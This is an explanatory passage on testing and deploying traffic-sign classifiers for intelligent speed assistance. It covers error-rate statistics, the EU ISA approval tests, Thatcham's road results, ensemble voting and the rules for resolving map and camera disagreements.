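Testing alone cannot establish an error rate as low as one in a million. By the rule of three, the classifier would have to read about three million different "30" speed-limit signs without a mistake, far more than any collection described here contains. Establishing a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 signs, which is expensive but possible. The developer of a standalone classifier therefore has to accept a higher error rate, restrict what the car may do with the answer, or add a second source of information so that the classifier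 does not have to meet the strict limit alone.

Refusals need a limit too, because a classifier could avoid every misreading by refusing every image. A refusal can also be as harmful as a wrong answer. If a car enters a 30 zone from an 80 road and keeps the old limit because the classifier refused to read the sign, it continues at 80, just as it would if the classifier had misread the 30 as an 80. The developer has to decide what the car does after a refusal before deciding how many refusals are acceptable.

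### Testing new signs, places and conditions

The test signs should come from places that supplied no training images, and all pictures of one sign should stay in the same set. The developer should choose the limits before the test and use the final test set only once.

Each important condition needs its own result. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misreads fewer than 1% of "30" speed-limit signs at night, the developer needs it to read about 300 different ones without a mistake. The developer can use the same 300 signs for rain, snow and low sun by photographing them in each, because each result covers only one condition. A country whose signs look different needs a new set. Approving a classifier for one country therefore takes much less work than approving it for ten, which is a good reason to start with a narrow use.

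Results for the most harmful confusions should appear separately from the overall accuracy. If a classifier misreads 0.5% of the signs showing a speed limit of 30, a developer still needs to know whether it read them as 20 or as 80.

### Unknown signs on Indian roads

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a system in which a detector finds each traffic sign and a ResNet-50 names it. They started the ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights and retrained it on 41 classes of Indian signs photographed at night and in bad weather. The system found and correctly named 75.3% of the signs in video of busy city streets, but only 37.1% in a separate video with unfamiliar types of sign and unusual versions of familiar ones.

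Most of the extra failures came from the classifier. Its average precision over all classes fell from 75.2% to 24.0%, while the detection score fell from 73.1 to 59.4. Mishra and colleagues say the main failure was that the network misclassified unfamiliar signs with high confidence. But their result combines unknown types of sign with odd versions of known ones, so it does not show how many unknown signs a confidence threshold would have rejected.

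A developer should test these cases separately. For unknown types, the developer should measure the share that the classifier still accepts at the threshold the car will use. For unusual versions of known signs, the developer should measure the share that the classifier names correctly, and count refusals separately from mistakes. Advertisements and other false detections need their own count, because a detector may pick up far more of them than unfamiliar signs.

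The European rules also require an ISA system to show the driver a dedicated signal when it has no speed limit available. It may show an assumed limit as well, but only with a prominent question mark beside it. This is a sensible way to handle a missing limit when there is a driver to see the warning.

### On the hardware in the car

The detector and classifier have to process video on a small computer while the car is moving. Mishra and colleagues ran theirs on a Jetson Orin Nano, an NVIDIA board that costs $399. They also tested three existing sign-recognition systems, first on selected still images and then on the videos those images came from. The detection score below is average precision, from 0 to 100, and the other columns show the percentage of all signs that the system found and named correctly.

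| System | Detection, images | Detection, video | Correct, images | Correct, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-LLTS | 90.0 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 63.0 |
| YOLO-TS | 90.8 | 70.5 | 89.7 | 72.9 |
| LENS-Net | 94.5 | 65.7 | 88.4 | 68.6 |

Detection fell by 20 to 30 points, and the share of correctly named signs fell by 17 to 21. The best detector on still images was not the best on video, so ranking detectors on still images would have been a poor way to choose a system.

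Part of the drop occurred because the still-image set excluded frames with severe glare or motion blur, while the video test included every frame. But the team trained its own system on images from the same recordings, so the training images probably showed many of the same physical signs. The system could score below 75.3% on new roads.

The system was also too slow to process every frame, managing about 13 frames per second, fewer than the camera supplies. The team therefore ran the detector on every third frame and carried the results forward in between, which raised the speed to about 32 frames per second on recorded video. During a 55-minute drive over 26 km, the speed fell to about 16 frames per second because detection took 66 milliseconds instead of 37 and each classification took 35 instead of 22. The team did not isolate the causes, but suspects the live camera, the recording of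 results and changes in processor speed. Heat was not a problem. The results given for this drive are mainly speeds and temperatures, so they show that the system can keep running but do not establish how accurately it reads signs.

The time also depends on how many signs are in view, up to 11 per frame in the city video. At the speeds measured in the car, the system would take nearly 0.4 seconds to classify 11 signs one after another, during which a car at 71 km/h travels more than 7 metres. The developer should measure the delay on the busiest roads. An average is misleading because it includes dark country roads, where the system was fastest partly because it missed so many signs.

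To steady its answers, the system settles on a label once it has appeared in at least three of the last five classifications with high enough confidence. This memory raised the share of correct signs on the city video from 64.8% to 75.3%. At about five classifications per second, settling on a label takes more than half a second, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 20 metres. A sign visible for only one second is classified about five times, which leaves little time to correct an early mistake.

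Developers often reduce the precision of a network's calculations to make it faster. On this board, lower precision changed the share of signs classified correctly by less than 0.1 percentage points and gave no useful gain in speed. This result covers only one network on one board, so the final version still needs its own test.

### Running it without control

Once the classifier works on the final hardware, it can run in cars on ordinary roads with its answers recorded but not used. People then compare these answers with the actual signs. This exposes missed signs, unusual designs and awkward camera angles that the developer did not think to include in a test set. How the developer scores these drives matters a great deal, as the European approval test shows.

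To pass, an ISA system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven:

score = 100% × distance with the correct limit / total distance

It must also reach 80% on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar roads. The test route is 400 km long, with at least a quarter on each road type, and at least 15% of the distance is driven in darkness. The testers can stop after 300 km if the score has settled. A car can therefore show the wrong limit for up to 40 km on the full route and still pass.

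An 80% score still allows many mistakes in towns. If 100 km of the route is urban and the limit changes every 500 metres, a car can show the wrong limit on 40 of the 200 stretches and still reach 80%. Correct readings along a long motorway with one limit can also offset errors elsewhere in the overall score.

A separate test checks whether the system recognises signs whose positions are missing from the car's map, so that a car cannot pass with map data alone. The testers choose at least three different numerical speed-limit signs of this kind, and the car must show each limit within two seconds of passing the sign. Reading three signs correctly is very little evidence of a low error rate. The manufacturer must supply documents showing that the system handles the other numerical signs in the official catalogue, but does not have to road-test them.

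### One wrong limit in four

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three new cars for more than three weeks and just over 4,500 miles. It scored them by distance and by event (whether the car showed the right speed limit each time the limit changed). Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for all three.

| Car | Correct by distance (%) | Correct by event (%) |
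|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3 | 74.3 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98 | 82.6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.39 | 90.3 |

The MG exceeded the European pass mark for distance but got about one in four speed-limit changes wrong. Thatcham did not count delays of up to two seconds as mistakes, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. A mistake could be either showing the wrong limit or missing the change altogether.

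The two scores together give a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of changes but over 8.7% of the distance. If all of that distance followed from failed changes, each failure lasted on average about a third of the distance between two changes, compared with about a sixth for the BMW. Many errors were therefore short, but a short error can still matter at the entrance to a village.

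The cars also differed in the size of their errors. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much larger. The car with the fewest errors could therefore have some of the largest, which neither percentage shows.

Salisbury (2026), in *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*, reports that cars displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, which do not exist on British roads. Al-Ani recommends filtering out such readings. A simple check against a list of legal limits would catch them, but it would not catch a 30 misread as an 80 in a country that has both.

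These results are for whole ISA systems, which can combine a camera with satellite positioning and maps. Al-Ani attributed the Tesla's errors partly to poor map data in the countryside and trouble reading LED signs. Nothing published about the three cars shows that they use ImageNet weights. The results therefore cannot be compared with a GTSRB score or used to work out how often the cars' classifiers were wrong. They show that a system can pass the official measure and still fail often at the moments that matter to a driver.

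Thatcham wants regulators to add event-based scoring, and Al-Ani suggests a minimum of 90%. Of the three cars, only the BMW would pass. According to Autocar, Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, is introducing road tests of about 1,200 miles, up from 60, in at least three European countries. Even long drives are limited evidence. Euro NCAP says in its protocol for speed assistance in lorries that the test is not meant to provide statistically significant evidence.

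In a trial where the system does not control the car, the developer should record every change of speed limit, the true and displayed speed limits, the delay in updating the display, and the distance over which any error lasted. The trial should continue until it includes enough examples to compare each dangerous confusion with the error limits set earlier, however many kilometres that takes, because even a long trial may cover mostly easy road.

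### After release

Signs and roads change during a car's life. Under the European rules, manufacturers must maintain the required ISA performance for at least 14 years after a vehicle is built and provide map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. A standalone classifier has no map to update, so its developer would have to retrain it when a country introduces a new sign design.

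Retraining can introduce new mistakes even when average accuracy improves. Suppose the old version misreads 20 of 2,000 test signs and the new one misreads 15. The new version may have corrected 15 old mistakes and made 10 new ones, some of which mistake a speed limit of 30 for 80. The developer should list every sign that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, score those mistakes by harm, and withhold the update if the scores exceed a set threshold. The developer should repeat these tests after any change of camera, image preparation or downloaded backbone, and should also repeat the earlier checks for tampering on any new weights.

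Errors are harder to find once cars are on the road. If the classifier works alone, nothing else in the car can check its answers, so a confident mistake looks the same as a correct answer. The developer can have people label a random sample of sign pictures, including some that the classifier answered with high confidence, because collecting only the doubtful cases would miss the most dangerous errors. Driver overrides can also help reveal errors, but drivers sometimes override a correct speed limit because they want to go faster.

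The European rules restrict what ISA systems may record about individual cases of speeding. A monitoring programme should therefore collect pictures of signs and the classifier's predictions, but not record how fast particular people drive.

### Does voting among several models help?

Engineers can reduce the dependence on a single classifier by running several and combining their answers, which they call N-version design. Gao and colleagues trained three networks of different designs, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same GTSRB training images. They used half of the 12,630 test images to set how much weight each network's answer gets and the other half to measure the results.

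The weights are inversely proportional to the risk scores, so a network that makes fewer severe mistakes has more influence. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. In weighted soft voting, the system multiplies each network's class probabilities by its weight, adds them up and picks the class with the highest total:

answer = the class k with the largest w_1 p_1(k) + w_2 p_2(k) + w_3 p_3(k)

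| Method | Accuracy (%) | Level 2 mistakes | Level 1 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.17 | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.37 | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13 | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88 | 17 | 56 |
| Soft voting, equal weights | 98.32 | 14 | 47 |
| Soft voting, safety weights | 98.40 | 11 | 24 |

Safety-weighted voting made six fewer severe mistakes than the best single network. Simple majority voting was slightly less accurate than that network because two weaker networks could outvote it. Soft voting with weights chosen by GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 98.50%, but it was not the safest combination, with 13 severe mistakes and 42 minor ones.

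The gain over EfficientNetB0 is small and uncertain, because six images could all show the same physical sign. When the team divided the test images again, safety-weighted voting made 14 severe mistakes compared with EfficientNetB0's 16, but minor mistakes rose from 25 to 28. On a second collection, ArTS, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 already made no severe mistakes on their own.

The team also tried the same weights in a vote that ignores the probabilities and counts only each network's chosen class. This gives almost no protection, because a network with more than half the total weight always determines the result. In the repeat experiment, this vote had the same accuracy and mistake counts as EfficientNetB0 alone.

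Voting helped more against deliberate tampering. Under the stronger of two attacks, which made small changes to the pixels, the single networks classified 47% to 57% of the images correctly, compared with 62% for safety-weighted voting. EfficientNetB0 made 118 severe mistakes, and the voting system made 48. A system that misreads more than a third of the signs is still unsafe, but the remaining mistakes were less harmful on average.

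### Why models fail together

The majority vote was wrong on 2.1% of the images, or about 134 of 6,315. If the three networks had made mistakes independently, at least two would have been wrong on about 0.3%, or 19 images, so the networks must often have failed on the same images despite their different designs.

The shared training set is one likely reason. If it lacks snow-covered signs or a newer design, none of the networks can learn them from it, and they all learn from the same wrong labels. Blur and glare are another reason, because every network receives the same damaged picture.

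Networks retrained from one ImageNet backbone have even more in common. If the backbone responds weakly to the detail that separates two signs, each new head receives the same weak feature. The networks can also inherit the same backdoor and the same vulnerability to altered pictures. Full fine-tuning makes them more different, but they still start from the same backbone weights. Changing only the random starting values of the new head is therefore a poor way to produce independent models.

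A simple model from safety engineering shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two systems fails on a share p of the signs, and a share β of those failures has a common cause. The chance that both fail is roughly

βp + (1 − β)²p²

If each network fails on one sign in 1,000 (p = 0.001) and the failures have no common causes, both networks fail on the same sign once in a million signs. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, both fail on about one sign in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Removing a shared cause then helps more than making each network slightly more accurate.

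A map is a better complement to a camera classifier because it does not depend on current lighting or on whether the sign is dirty. Maps have other faults, such as missing temporary speed limits at roadworks. A map also helps less if its makers used a similar classifier to read the signs, since the map and the car might then have the same error.

### Combining successive images

A car can also get several answers from one classifier as it approaches a sign. *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows* (Atif, Zoppi and colleagues, 2022) combined the latest image with the one or two before it. The most successful method, stacking, trains a second classifier on the first one's class scores for these images. This second classifier can learn, for example, that a certain pattern of uncertain scores usually belongs to a particular sign. The study compared stacking with LSTM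 networks, which process a series step by step and carry information forward.

The best single-image classifiers scored 100% on German signs, 99.72% on Belgian signs and 96.03% on an Italian collection. With windows of two or three images, some of the stacking classifiers made no mistakes on any of the three collections. The Italian result is the most informative, because the German score had no room for improvement.

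A perfect score on these collections does not mean that using successive images removes all errors. The published GTSRB test images do not come in series, so the German result may not be comparable with official test scores. A window of successive images helps with a brief fault, such as blur in one frame, but much less with a lasting one, such as the dirt in the ten-frame votes by Groß and colleagues.

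Using successive images and combining several models therefore reduce different kinds of error. Neither adds information that the camera did not record, but a map or a person can.

### When is one classifier enough?

Using a classifier on its own is easiest to justify where mistakes do little harm and someone can correct them later. A road authority that uses one to list its signs can send doubtful images to a person and check a random sample of the rest. At 99% accuracy, a list of 100,000 signs would contain about 1,000 errors. That is tolerable for planning maintenance, but less so if carmakers later copy the list into maps used to control vehicle speed.

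Advice to a driver is a harder case. The driver can see the road and ignore a wrong limit, so a single misreading rarely causes an accident. The indirect harm may be greater. Thatcham's engineer told Auto Express that people switch off speed-limit assistance because it is wrong too often, and they then lose any safety benefit it offers. Some drivers may also come to trust the display and stop looking for signs. A standalone classifier could be acceptable here if it is accurate where the limit changes, shows when a reading is uncertain and leaves the driver in control of the speed.

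The evidence favours using a second source of information when sign readings control the vehicle. Tests of a realistic size cannot show that a classifier misreads fewer than one sign in a million, and its confidence becomes less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The European Commission describes the combination of a camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art, with the best real-world performance and reliability.

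The main argument against redundancy is that it adds cost, delay and new ways to fail. Three networks need more computing time than one, maps go out of date, and the car needs a rule for resolving disagreements. The Thatcham results also show that access to several sources does not guarantee good answers.

Testing should cover the rule for resolving disagreements between the classifier and the map as thoroughly as the classifier itself. Under the European regulation, a numerical speed-limit sign that is actually present should take precedence over any other information in the vehicle. This makes sense at roadworks, where the map is often wrong. But if a car treats whatever its classifier reports as the actual sign, a 30 sign misread as 80 will override the correct limit from the map.

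A safer rule would let the car slow down gently based on the classifier alone, but speed up only if the map or a driver confirms the higher limit. A single misreading of 30 as 80 would then have no effect, and misreading 80 as 30 would cause an unnecessary but gradual slowdown. If such slowdowns happened often, drivers would switch the system off and following traffic would face more risk, so the classifier would also have to keep the rate of that error below a set maximum.
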